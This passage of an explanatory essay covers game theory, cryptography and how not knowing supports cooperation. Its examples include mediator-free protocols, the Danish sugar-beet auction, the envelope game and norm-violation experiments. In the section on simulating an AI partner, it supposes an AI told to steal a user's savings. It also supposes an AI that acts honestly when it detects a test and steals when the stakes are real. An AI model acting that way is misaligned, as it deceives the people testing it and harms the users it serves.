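Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), used this gap to replace the mediator. Their protocol starts from a public list of equally likely pairs of actions. Under the best rule for chicken, the players yield together half the time and each presses alone a quarter of the time, so the list has four pairs, two of which are "both yield".

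Encryption turns a message into a code that only someone with the right key can read. Jun creates two keys. He publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other, which decrypts it. Each encryption also uses a fresh random number, so two encryptions of "yield" look unrelated.

Suppose Jun shuffles the list into this order:

| Row | Jun's half | Karin's half |
|---|---|---|
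| 1 | Press | Yield |
| 2 | Yield | Yield |
| 3 | Yield | Press |
| 4 | Yield | Yield |

The players then proceed as follows:

1. Jun encrypts all eight entries separately and sends them to Karin in this order. She sees eight meaningless codes.
2. Karin secretly picks a row, say row 2. If she returned the code for Jun's half unchanged, he would recognize it and know her half too. She therefore disguises it by changing its random number, which she can do without knowing the message.
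3. Jun decrypts the disguised code and reads "yield". It could have come from row 2, 3 or 4, so he thinks there is a two-in-three chance that Karin will yield.
4. Jun tells Karin what her half of every row is, along with the random numbers he used. She encrypts her half of row 2 again to check that it matches the code he first sent, and reads "yield". That could be her half of three different pairs, and Jun yields in two of them.

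Each player ends up with the same information that an honest mediator would have given them.

The disguise in step 2 is possible with several kinds of encryption, including one called ElGamal. Jun picks a secret number x and publishes g and h = gˣ, where all calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime. To encrypt m, he picks a random r and computes

(gʳ, m · hʳ)

He decrypts it by raising the first part to the power x, which gives hʳ, and dividing the second part by hʳ. Karin can pick her own random number s and multiply the first part by gˢ and the second by hˢ. This produces (gʳ⁺ˢ, m · hʳ⁺ˢ), a new encryption of the same message.

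### Proving honesty without giving away secrets

Either player could cheat. Jun could encrypt three copies of "Jun presses, Karin yields" and one of "Jun yields, Karin presses". Karin's halves would look right in step 4, but Jun would average 5.75 and she would average 3.25, just as if the mediator had leaked to him. Karin could ignore the list in step 2, send Jun her own encryption of "yield", and press.

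Each therefore has to give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Jun can shuffle and disguise his encrypted list again to make a second one. Karin then tosses a coin to decide whether he must decrypt the second list to show that it contains the agreed pairs, or show how its rows match those of the first. Neither answer reveals the order of the first list. If the first list is false, Jun can prepare for one request but not both, so he has at most a 50% chance of passing the test. After 20 repetitions, each with a new second list, his chance of passing them all is less than one in a million.

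Karin similarly proves that the code she returned is a disguised copy of one on the list, without revealing which. Dodis and colleagues found that the players can combine all the steps and proofs into five messages.

### When a player quits

These proofs expose cheating, but a player caught cheating can still go fishing. Jun also learns his half before Karin learns hers, so he could quit the protocol if he doesn't like what he learns. Quitting early is a difficult problem in ordinary cryptography, but here the players still have to choose how to fish, so one can punish the other through that choice.

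If one player quits, Dodis and colleagues have the honest player choose the action that minimizes the quitter's best possible payoff. If Jun quits, Karin presses, and Jun can get at most 2, by yielding. If he continues after reading "yield", his expected payoff is ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 4.67. In any game, quitting is no better than continuing, because a recommended action is a best reply to what the other player is likely to do, and the punishment makes the best reply worth as little as possible.

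Dodis and colleagues proved that two players can use such a protocol to get the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium. A player with realistic computing power can gain only a negligible amount by cheating. The result assumes that secure protocols for two people exist, which in practice means that certain mathematical problems, such as recovering x from gˣ, are too hard to solve. The players must also be able to exchange messages before the game and then act at the same time.

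### When the punishment hurts the punisher

Karin's threat is believable because she gets 7 if she presses and Jun yields. In other games, the punishment may hurt the punisher so much that nobody expects them to carry it out. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, looked for protocols without such empty threats. In their protocol, if one player quits, both then play the ordinary equilibrium that is worst for the quitter, so the punisher has no reason to back down. They proved that this works for rules that choose at random among ordinary equilibria, provided no other such rule is better for both players. These rules need only a fair public coin toss, so the result doesn't cover gains that depend on privacy, such as the increase from 4.67 to 5.25.

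In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen found that a protocol can replace the mediator using only credible punishments if and only if every recommendation is worth at least as much to its recipient as that player's worst ordinary equilibrium. Chicken meets this condition because a recommendation to yield is worth 4.67, while each player's worst equilibrium is worth 2.

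Other games don't meet this condition. Suppose a mediator's rule gives each player 6 on average, but one recommendation is worth only 4 to the player who receives it. The game's only ordinary equilibrium gives both players 5. Karin can hold Jun to 3, but only by reducing her own payoff to 3. If Jun receives the bad recommendation, he will quit, because he expects Karin to play the equilibrium that gives them both 5 rather than punish him. Both would have preferred the mediator's rule beforehand, but they can't sustain it.

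Letting Karin learn her half first doesn't help, even though Jun can then no longer keep it from her by quitting. When he sees the bad recommendation, he can send her a complete record of what he has seen. She then knows his recommendation, so they can only play an ordinary equilibrium, and he gets 5. Revealing both halves a little at a time fails for the same reason. Hubáček and colleagues show that in infinitely many games, both players would prefer an equilibrium that no protocol can reach without empty threats.

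They also show that some games require strong cryptography. In one version of chicken, each player gets 15 if both yield and 0 if both press. If only one presses, that player gets 21 and the other gets 6. Any protocol that gives the players 14 each could be used to build oblivious transfer, a method of sending information without knowing how much the recipient has learned. Cryptographers can use oblivious transfer to build a secure protocol for any calculation between two people.

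### Using more players instead of encryption

If Jun and Karin have two neighbours who will help, they may not need encryption. Bárány proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) that four players can always replace the mediator, even if they have unlimited computing power.

*Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2002) gives a simple version of the basic idea. One player scrambles the list of outcomes twice. A second picks an entry from the scrambled list, without knowing what it stands for, and passes it to a third. The first player then gives the third a key that reveals only the third player's own action from that entry. To prevent lying, Bárány has two players send each message, so the recipient can tell if one of them has changed it.

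Gerardi points out that Bárány's scheme can also depend on empty threats. Punishing a liar may hurt the punishers, and a player who receives two conflicting messages may prefer not to report them. Gerardi solves this with five players by having three of them send each message and the recipient trust the majority. *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) shows that four players are enough.

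Elchanan Ben-Porath proposed a protocol for three players in which players punish cheating by switching to an ordinary equilibrium that is worse for everyone. The protocol is flawed because it always ends within a fixed number of rounds. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) proved that no such protocol can work for every three-player game, because at some point the punishment stops deterring cheats. A protocol of random length can work, and takes a constant number of rounds on average.

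Their paper completes a set of thresholds that they began with Rica Gonen in 2006. Let n be the number of players, k the largest number of self-interested players who might cheat together, and t the number who might do anything, however much it costs them. The last two columns give the smallest group that can replace the mediator in every game:

| What the players have | Condition | One selfish cheat (k = 1, t = 0) | One selfish cheat and one malicious player (k = 1, t = 1) |
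|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| Private channels, known payoffs and a punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
| A way to broadcast to everyone | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | n > k + t | 2 | 3 |

In the last three rows, a player who cheats may still gain a tiny amount. Groups below these thresholds can replace the mediator in some games but not all.

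The thresholds also depend on message delays. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) shows that when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, players without cryptography need n > 4k instead of n > 3k, even if nobody is malicious. With such delays, players can't tell whether someone has refused to send a message or the message is late.

All of these methods still require trust. Jun and Karin's neighbours could secretly side with one of them, and somebody has to run the directory of keys. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they have moved the trust elsewhere, but argue that people may find a directory easier to trust than a mediator.

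### Deposits instead of privacy

Jun and Karin wouldn't need private recommendations if they could put money at stake. In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo propose that both players pay a deposit into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and handles the money by fixed rules. The contract publicly announces what each player should do, and each gets their deposit back only if the other confirms that they followed the announcement.

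If the contract tells both to yield and each has deposited 2, a player who presses gains 1 but loses the deposit. So both yield and get 6, which no mediator who only makes recommendations could achieve. But Jun could threaten to withhold his confirmation unless Karin pays him. Hubáček and Yeo find that the scheme is safe from such extortion in a one-off game if both players get the same payoff, but they assume players are identifiable and can go to court.

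### The Danish sugar-beet auction

Cryptography can also replace a mediator who computes an outcome from people's private information. In secure multiparty computation, several parties jointly calculate a result without revealing anything about their inputs beyond what the result implies.

In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe what they believe was the first large-scale practical use of secure multiparty computation. Danish farmers grew sugar beets under contracts with Danisco, the country's only beet processor. After the EU cut its support for beet production, the farmers needed a national auction to move these contracts to the farms where production paid best. Bids would reveal how productive each farm was, so farmers didn't want Danisco to see them while it was renegotiating its terms. But Danisco wouldn't let the farmers' association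 run the auction alone, because some contracts served as security for debts that farmers owed it. An outside auctioneer would have been expensive.

Danisco, the association and a research project each ran one of three servers, and the system split every bid among them. Suppose a farmer wants to buy 100 tons. The farmer's computer picks a random slope, say 37, and draws a straight line that starts at 100. The servers receive the next three points on the line: 137, 174 and 211. A line through a single point could start anywhere, so no server can work out the bid, but any two could. If another farmer bids for 300 tons with a slope of −50, the servers receive 250, 200 and 150. Each adds its two numbers, which gives 387, 374 and 361. These lie on a line that starts at 400, the total demand. (The real system keeps only remainders after division by a large prime, so that the size of a number gives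 no clue to the bid.)

The servers compared total supply and demand at a middle price, then raised or lowered the price until the two were as close as possible. They revealed only the final price and how much each bidder would trade at it. According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, the computation took about 30 minutes on 14 January 2008. There were 1,200 bidders, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands.

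The system kept bids secret from any single server, but two colluding servers could have read them all. It also assumed that the servers would run the protocol correctly. Bogetoft and colleagues considered this acceptable because none of the three parties running the servers seriously suspected the others of sabotage, and all three preferred to "choose not to know" the bids rather than be responsible for keeping them secret.

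In a survey, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important. This doesn't show how much secrecy improved the auction, because the survey covered only people who had already bid and there was no ordinary auction to compare it with. Danisco and the association also badly needed a cheap national market, secure or not. The clearest benefit was avoiding a negotiation over who could see the bids, which might have stopped the project.

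### Negotiation between AI agents

Researchers are now adapting these methods for AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf. *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi, 2025) tests a protocol in which agents search for a deal on several issues at once. It reveals only the final agreement, whereas an earlier protocol exposed some information about the agents' preferences by revealing each proposal they considered. With 17 agents, the new protocol took 10,659 seconds (about three hours) on a laptop. The Danish auction served far more people in less time, partly because it needed little more than addition and comparison.

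Protected hardware is an alternative. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), Intel, AMD and ARM all have versions of it, and outsiders can verify which program is running inside.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes how to use such hardware to sell an invention. A buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once the inventor has explained it, the buyer can use it for free. The buyer and the inventor therefore each send an AI agent into the protected area, where both agents can examine the invention. If they agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention and the payment commitment together. If they don't, it deletes everything, so the buyer learns nothing. Because real hardware has flaws, the design divides the secret among several suppliers'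 systems, so that breaking into one doesn't reveal it.

Both approaches rely on keys that agents couldn't keep secret if others could read their full code and memory. The agents must also know whom they are dealing with. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports that common protocols for connecting agents have gaps in how they verify an agent's capabilities and the origin of its messages. These gaps matter most when an agent passes work to another organization's agent, since a secure negotiation is of little use to a buyer whose agent is negotiating with an impostor.

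## Choosing not to examine a partner

The three parties that ran the Danish auction chose not to know the farmers' bids. In ordinary dealings, people also choose not to learn more about a partner, or about how much they would give up by helping, even when they could easily find out. Farid left Erin's mortgages unexamined because checking them would have cost more than it saved. But checking can do harm even when it is free, because it may change how the person who checks behaves or what the partner expects.

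### Helping without checking the cost

People tend to trust a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how long it is. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) explain this with what they call the envelope game.

Suppose Lena and Marek play it. In each round, Lena receives a sealed envelope containing the amount she could gain by cheating Marek. She can look inside or leave it closed, and then she cooperates or cheats. Marek sees whether she looked and what she did, and decides whether to continue. The payoffs are:

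- If Lena cooperates, each gets 1.
- If she cheats, she gets the amount in the envelope and Marek loses 5. The amount is 2 with a probability of 80% and 12 with a probability of 20%.
- If Marek continues, there is an 80% chance of another round.

First, suppose Marek will leave if Lena looks or cheats. If she never looks and always cooperates, she expects 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5. If she looks, Marek will leave whatever she does next, so she may as well cheat. Cheating earns her 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 on average, whether or not she looks first. She therefore leaves the envelope closed and cooperates.

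Now suppose Marek will leave only if Lena cheats. She loses nothing by looking, and if she finds 12 she will cheat to get it, because continued cooperation is worth only 5. She would cooperate in four rounds out of five, but Marek would still lose 0.2 a round on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5), so he would do better to leave after the first round. If Lena expects that, she cheats immediately and gets 4, while Marek loses 5. If she could have shown him that she hadn't looked, each would have had an expected payoff of 5.

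In general, let a be Lena's payoff from cooperating, w the chance of another round, and p the chance that the temptation is the small amount c₁ and not the large amount c₂. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

a/(1 − w) ≥ p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₂

Cooperating after looking is an equilibrium only if

a/(1 − w) ≥ c₂

In the example, the left side is 5, which exceeds the average temptation of 4 but not the largest temptation of 12, so only the first condition holds. As with Ada and Ben's coin, not knowing replaces a separate constraint for each case with their average. Bad outcomes remain possible, because it is always an equilibrium for Lena to cheat and Marek to leave.

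Marek leaves a partner who looked, even if she still cooperated and did him no harm. Hoffman and colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance that Lena will look, he is better off taking notice when she does. They also simulated two populations in which more successful strategies spread, and found that cooperation without looking could emerge and last. With the payoffs above, it is enough if about 68% of people in Marek's position object to looking. If fewer did, Lena would gain by looking and cheating whenever she found 12.

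The arrangement fails if Lena can look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people often give themselves away when they deliberate, for example by reacting slowly or blushing. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the idea to people who interact only once. Not looking makes someone a more attractive partner in this setting because it suggests that large temptations won't sway them.

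### Evidence that people trust those who don't calculate

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. In one, participants could check the exact cost of helping before deciding whether to help. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to help without calculating if others could observe how they decided. Participants who helped without calculating seemed more trustworthy to others than those who calculated before helping, and they were in fact more trustworthy.

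Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried to replicate one central result from each of 26 published experiments. The result from Jordan and colleagues did not replicate, although the new sample had 1,826 participants and the original had 735. Holzmeister and colleagues warn that failing to replicate one result doesn't necessarily mean a paper's other findings would also fail to replicate. Even so, the experimental support for the envelope game is now much weaker than it looked in 2016.

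Hoffman and colleagues also wanted to explain why people seem to cooperate more when they decide quickly, but this finding has a similar problem. *Registered Replication Report*, which repeated a 2012 experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, found no sign that time pressure causes cooperation. People who met the deadline did contribute more, but this may be because cooperative people were more likely to meet it.

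### An owner who doesn't ask why

In the envelope game, Lena avoids information about her own temptation. An employer may also gain by avoiding information about an employee. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that easier access to information about an employee's performance can weaken incentives, because it makes the employer's threats less credible.

Suppose Nadia hires Oskar to run a shop for a year. He is equally likely to be talented or not, and neither of them knows which. A talented manager has an 80% chance of a good year if he works hard and 40% if he doesn't. An untalented one has a 20% chance either way. Working hard lowers Oskar's payoff by 1, and keeping the job for a second year raises it by 10.

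If Nadia sees only the year's result, she will replace Oskar after a bad one, because a manager who worked hard and failed has only a 20% chance of being talented, while a new manager has a 50% chance. Hard work raises Oskar's chance of a good year by 20 percentage points on average, which is worth 2 to him, so he works hard.

Now suppose Nadia can easily find out why the year went badly. If she learns that Oskar is talented but was lazy, she will keep him, because a replacement would probably be worse. If she learns that he is untalented, she will replace him even after a good year. Her threat to dismiss him for a bad result is therefore not credible. Oskar's effort no longer affects whether he keeps his job, so he stops making any.

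| | Nadia sees only the result | Nadia also learns his talent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good first year | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that the second year's manager is talented | 65% | 75% |
| Chance of a good second year, if nobody works hard in it | 33% | 35% |

The information helps Nadia choose a manager for the second year, but the improvement is too small to make up for the effort lost in the first. She would be right to investigate if talent mattered more, if effort mattered less, or if she could commit in advance to dismissing Oskar after any bad year. Without that commitment, choosing not to investigate has a similar effect.

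Crémer's *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009) shows that restricting the flow of information between an employer and an employee can also give the employee stronger incentives to reveal what they privately know. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) presents a model in which observers who are unsure of people's loyalty may demand a costly display of it, even from those who claim a good excuse.

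### Diamonds by the box

Buyers who examine goods to get the best ones may spend a lot of effort without making the goods any more valuable. Kenney and Klein (1983), in *The Economics of Block Booking*, used this to explain how De Beers sold rough diamonds. The company sorted its stones into categories, but stones within a category still differed in value. It filled a box roughly to each buyer's order and set a price. Buyers could inspect their box, but they had to take all of it or none, and De Beers stopped inviting those who refused.

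Suppose half the stones in a category are worth 120 and half 80, and it costs a buyer 2 to examine one. If De Beers offers single stones at 98, examining a stone first lets a buyer avoid a loss of 18 half the time. This saves 9 on average, which is more than the 2 it costs, so every buyer examines the stones. Buyers take the stones worth 120, and De Beers can get no more than 80 for each of the rest.

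Suppose De Beers instead sells boxes of 100 random stones for 9,800. A box is worth 10,000 on average, and because good and bad stones largely offset each other, it is seldom worth much less than its price. Examining every stone would cost a buyer 200, but refusing any box worth less than 9,800 would save only about 17 on average. The buyer therefore does better to buy the box without examining it, even if refusing a box would not put future invitations at risk.

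As with Erin's debt, buyers had little to gain by looking, but they had to trust De Beers to fill the boxes fairly. If it could secretly keep the best stones for favoured customers, the others would have to start examining their boxes again. De Beers was also a near-monopolist, so its threat to drop a buyer was unusually powerful. A seller with many competitors might lose customers who insist on choosing.

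### When control signals distrust

Checking on people can also offend them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave participants playing workers 120 points each and let them choose how many to give an employer, who received twice that number. The employer could first require a minimum or leave the choice open. Most workers gave less when the employer set a minimum. Many of those who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

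A minimum also forces selfish workers to give something, so it can help the employer overall. Suppose that without a minimum, three workers out of ten would give nothing and the other seven would give 30 points each. A minimum of 10 gains 30 points from the first three, so the employer comes out ahead unless the other seven cut their contributions by more than about 4 points each. In the experiment, the net effect depended on how high the minimum was.

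In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with the lower minimums. Some workers again reacted badly, but usually not enough to outweigh the benefit of control. The original result is therefore evidence only that control can backfire.

These experiments test restriction rather than inspection, because an employer who sets a minimum learns nothing new about the worker. A worker might object less to an employer who only watches, but might also find watching just as distrustful, particularly if the employer singles out one person.

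### Telling players how able their partner is

Information about a partner's ability can reduce cooperation even if nobody takes offence. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt a standard reasoning test of 36 visual puzzles. Participants then played repeated games with a series of anonymous partners. In some sessions, they saw their own score and a narrow range containing their partner's score.

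One hundred of them played a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. If only one cheated, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner.

Disclosure made players about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round of a match. The effect was larger when the partners' scores were further apart, and it came mainly from players who knew they had the higher score. The evidence for players with the lower score was mixed. Lower scorers earned about 2.3 points less in first rounds, while higher scorers gained nothing significant from knowing their partner had done worse.

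Greed can't easily explain this, because cheating a cooperative partner gained only 2 points and risked losing much larger future gains. A player might expect a partner either to always cheat or to cooperate only until someone cheats. Under these payoffs, that player should start by cooperating if the second type is more than about 16% likely. Lambrecht and colleagues conclude that higher scorers trusted their partners less, perhaps because they doubted that a lower scorer would see the value of long-term cooperation.

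The other participants played battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. If they coordinated, one got 48 and the other got less. If they failed, both got 0. When the smaller payoff was 25, disclosure led higher scorers to insist on their preferred outcome more often, but they didn't get it more often, and coordination fell by about 5 percentage points.

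When the smaller payoff was only 12, disclosure had no significant effect on coordination. Higher scorers no longer insisted more, and lower scorers got their preferred outcome about 5 percentage points more often than without disclosure. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that lower scorers had more to lose by giving in, and that higher scorers anticipated this. So the harm from disclosure depends on the game, and people with low scores don't always have a reason to hide them.

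### Paying to simulate a partner

A test score gives only a rough idea of what a partner will do, but someone with an AI partner's code may be able to run a copy and see exactly what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can do this by giving up some of their payoff.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Alice can't tell whether the AI is honest, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither gains anything.

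Now suppose Bobble shares enough code for Alice to simulate the AI for $7,000. If she always did so, Bobble would never steal. But if Bobble never stole, she would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and then stealing would pay. In the equilibrium that helps them, both choose partly at random:

- Bobble steals with a probability of 7%. Trusting blindly then costs Alice an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 more than simulating, before she pays for the simulation, so she is indifferent.
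- Alice trusts blindly with a probability of 1/6 and otherwise simulates. Stealing then earns Bobble 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 on average, the same as honesty.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the simulation cost $2,000, Alice would use it just as often, but Bobble would steal only 2% of the time and Alice's gain would rise to $22,500. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, roughly speaking, whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated, a cheap enough simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. That equilibrium isn't guaranteed, because Alice may still expect Bobble to steal and refuse to deal with it.

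Simulation can also destroy cooperation. In another of their games, one player proposes a joint business that will earn each partner 100. The second player keeps their share in an account protected by a random four-letter password. The proposer could try to steal that share by guessing the password, which would bring the proposer's total to 200 and leave the second player with −10. But there are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess means jail, which the game counts as −999. The proposer therefore doesn't try, and the business goes ahead.

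If the proposer can easily simulate the second player, it can learn the password and steal safely and profitably. The second player therefore refuses to join, and both get 0. The proposer would like to promise not to simulate, but that promise, like Ada's promise to ignore the coin, isn't believable. Both players would be better off if simulation were too difficult to be worthwhile.

The ability to simulate can even hurt only the player who has it. In this game, the first payoff goes to the player who chooses the row:

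| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better by choosing left, so the row player chooses down and gets 2. But a column player who expects to be simulated can choose right, knowing that the row player will see this and respond with up. The row player then gets only 1. This can happen even if simulation is free and optional for the row player.

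Alice needs to know only whether the AI will steal, while the second player in the joint business needs to keep a password secret. A simulation that revealed a partner's intentions but not their passwords could therefore help Alice without doing harm in the joint business. In Kovařík and colleagues' model, however, a simulation reveals everything the other player will do. The model also assumes that only one side can simulate, so it leaves out agents that read each other's code. It further assumes that the simulated AI can't tell a test from the real event. An AI that could might behave honestly in every simulation and steal only when the money was real. Bobble could get the same result by giving Alice the code of a different AI.

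## Not knowing how often others break the rules

Nadia could choose whether to find out why her shop had a bad year, but nobody can find out how often people in general break the rules, because most tax evasion, fare dodging and lying never comes to light. The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz (1968) argued in *Über die Präventivwirkung des Nichtwissens* ("On the Preventive Effect of Ignorance") that this ignorance helps to sustain social norms, which are shared rules about what people ought to do.

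### Why full exposure might destroy a norm

Opp's argument in *The Beneficial and Unintended Consequences of False Beliefs about Norm Violation* starts with a useful norm that people believe is rarely broken and that few people are punished for breaking. If credible evidence then shows that violations are common, people who complied partly because they thought everyone else did so will break the norm more often and accept it less.

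Punishment also works less well when every violation is known. *Das Dunkelfeld* (Hefendehl, 2026) quotes Popitz's list of three things that seem impossible: a society in which all behaviour is visible, a system of norms that could survive the discovery of every violation, and a system of punishment that could protect those norms while dealing with every case. Authorities can handle only so many cases. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) notes that most people in the US and UK pay their taxes even though the tax authorities couldn't prosecute widespread evasion. A penalty also carries less shame if most of the neighbours have had one. Blog der Republik, a German online magazine, cites Popitz's remark that punishment works only as long as the majority doesn't get what it deserves.

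### A tram line with 100 passengers

Suppose 100 people ride a tram every day. Twenty never pay, 20 always pay, and the other 60 pay unless they think too many passengers are cheating. Twenty of these 60 stop paying if they believe there are more than 15 cheats, another 20 if they believe there are more than 35, and the last 20 if they believe there are more than 55.

Inspectors catch five cheats a day, and passengers assume there are no others, so only the 20 who never pay cheat. If a newspaper reports the true number, 20, the first group of waverers stops paying and the number rises to 40. A second report raises it to 60, and a third to 80, where it stays.

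On another line, passengers tolerate more cheating by others. The three groups of waverers have limits of 45, 65 and 85 instead of 15, 35 and 55.

| Number of cheats that passengers believe in | Actual cheats on the first line | Actual cheats on the second line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 60 | 80 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 | 60 |

If passengers on the second line believe that 80 people cheat, 60 actually do. Publishing the figure of 60 reduces cheating to 40, and publishing the figure of 40 reduces it to 20. If passengers had believed that only five people cheat, publishing the true figure would have made no difference.

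Let F(b) be the number of people who cheat if everyone believes that b people do. When F(b) is greater than b, people are underestimating the problem, and publishing the true number can only increase cheating or leave it unchanged. When F(b) is less than b, publishing it can only reduce cheating or leave it unchanged. Once people know that b people cheat, that number can last only if F(b) = b. On the first line, F(20) is not 20, so cheating can stay that low only while people don't know the true number. On the second line, F(20) = 20, so cheating can stay at 20 even after the number is published.

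So far, passengers have reacted only to each other. Suppose they also react to the risk of a fine, and the tram company can process ten fines a day. If it catches five of the 20 cheats, each has a 25% chance of a fine. If it could identify all 20, it could fine half of them, which might deter enough people to stop the collapse. But if 80 people were already cheating, each would face only a 12.5% chance of a fine even if the company identified them all, and everyone would see 70 known cheats go free.

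### Telling people how much others lie

Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, tested whether violations spread even when nobody can be punished. They had 466 people roll a die in private and report the result, so nobody could tell whether any individual had lied. A report of one to five paid that many Swiss francs and a six paid nothing, so honest reports would have paid 2.5 francs on average.

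*„The Preventive Effect of Ignorance“ on the Compliance with Social Norms*, an earlier presentation by Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, gives more detail. Before a second roll, some participants saw the results that people had reported in a previous study, others saw those reported in their own group, and a control group saw nothing. Average claims rose by 0.25 francs among those shown the previous study's results and by 0.27 among those shown their own group's, but fell by 0.23 in the control group. Both differences from the control group were statistically significant, but nearly half of each came from the control group's fall, which may have been due to chance.

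The tram example suggests that the effect should depend on what people believed beforehand. Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, looked for this in a similar experiment with 240 people in groups of ten. Participants rolled the die 12 times in each of four paid rounds. Some estimated what the others had reported, with a bonus for accuracy, and then saw the actual figures. Others made estimates but never saw the figures. Rauhut calculated the share of liars from the number of fives in excess of the one in six expected by chance:

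| | Not told what others reported | Told what others reported |
|---|---|---|
| People whose estimates were too low | 12.7% lied | 25.6% lied |
| People whose estimates were too high | 56.3% lied | 21.8% lied |

On average, information raised participants' claims slightly but not significantly. Rauhut concludes that this average combines two large effects in opposite directions.

The way Rauhut sorted participants makes this less certain. The table covers the last three rounds and groups people by their estimates in those same rounds, when the informed participants had already seen earlier figures. Among uninformed people, those who lie a lot may also expect others to lie, so the group with high estimates would contain many liars. Once people have seen real figures, a slightly high or low estimate is a much weaker sign of how much they lie. The two informed groups would then have similar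 rates of lying, as they did, even if information had changed nobody's behaviour.

Other evidence on lying is also mixed. In a large preregistered study by Dimant, van Kleef and Shalvi (2019), participants received a true message about what others had done or approved of, then played a game in which they could lie for a bonus. The messages had no effect on honesty.

Rauhut cites a field study in which households learned how their energy use compared with their neighbourhood's average. Households above the average cut back, but those below it used more unless the message also praised them for using little. Anyone who publishes violation rates might therefore limit the damage by making clear that most people disapprove of violations.

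### A bribery game with weak and strong leaders

Disclosure may also have a different effect if someone can punish. Muthukrishna and three colleagues tested this in a 2017 experiment with 274 people in Canada, using a game that researchers have since given to language models. In each round, players in groups of four to seven received ten points, which they could keep, contribute to a shared pool or offer to a leader. The leader could punish each player, accept the player's offer or do nothing. The computer picked a new leader at random every round.

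In "rich" groups, every point in the pool returned 0.6 points to each player, and in "poor" groups it returned 0.3. A strong leader could take three points from a player for each tax point spent on punishment, while a weak leader could take one. Allowing bribes reduced average contributions to the pool by 25%, and strong leaders were about twice as likely as weak ones to accept bribes.

The researchers then disclosed either the leader's own contribution or everything the leader did, including taking bribes. The table shows how each policy changed contributions compared with the bribery game without disclosure. The changes are in points out of ten, converted approximately from the paper's standardized units.

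| | Leader's contribution disclosed | All the leader's actions disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor group, weak leader | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Poor group, strong leader | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Rich group, weak leader | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Rich group, strong leader | +0.4 | +1.0 |

In poor groups with weak leaders, disclosing the leader's contribution lowered players' contributions. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that the disclosure showed players how little most leaders gave. But the drop was small and occurred in only one of the eight comparisons. Full disclosure never significantly lowered contributions, and in poor groups with strong leaders it brought them almost back to their level without bribery.

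This supports the view that transparency about past actions works better when someone can enforce the rules. But rich groups also benefited under weak leaders, so strong punishment wasn't always necessary. Ordinary players couldn't punish their leader, although any of them might lead the next round, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when the public can punish corrupt officials.

### Keeping other countries' violations secret

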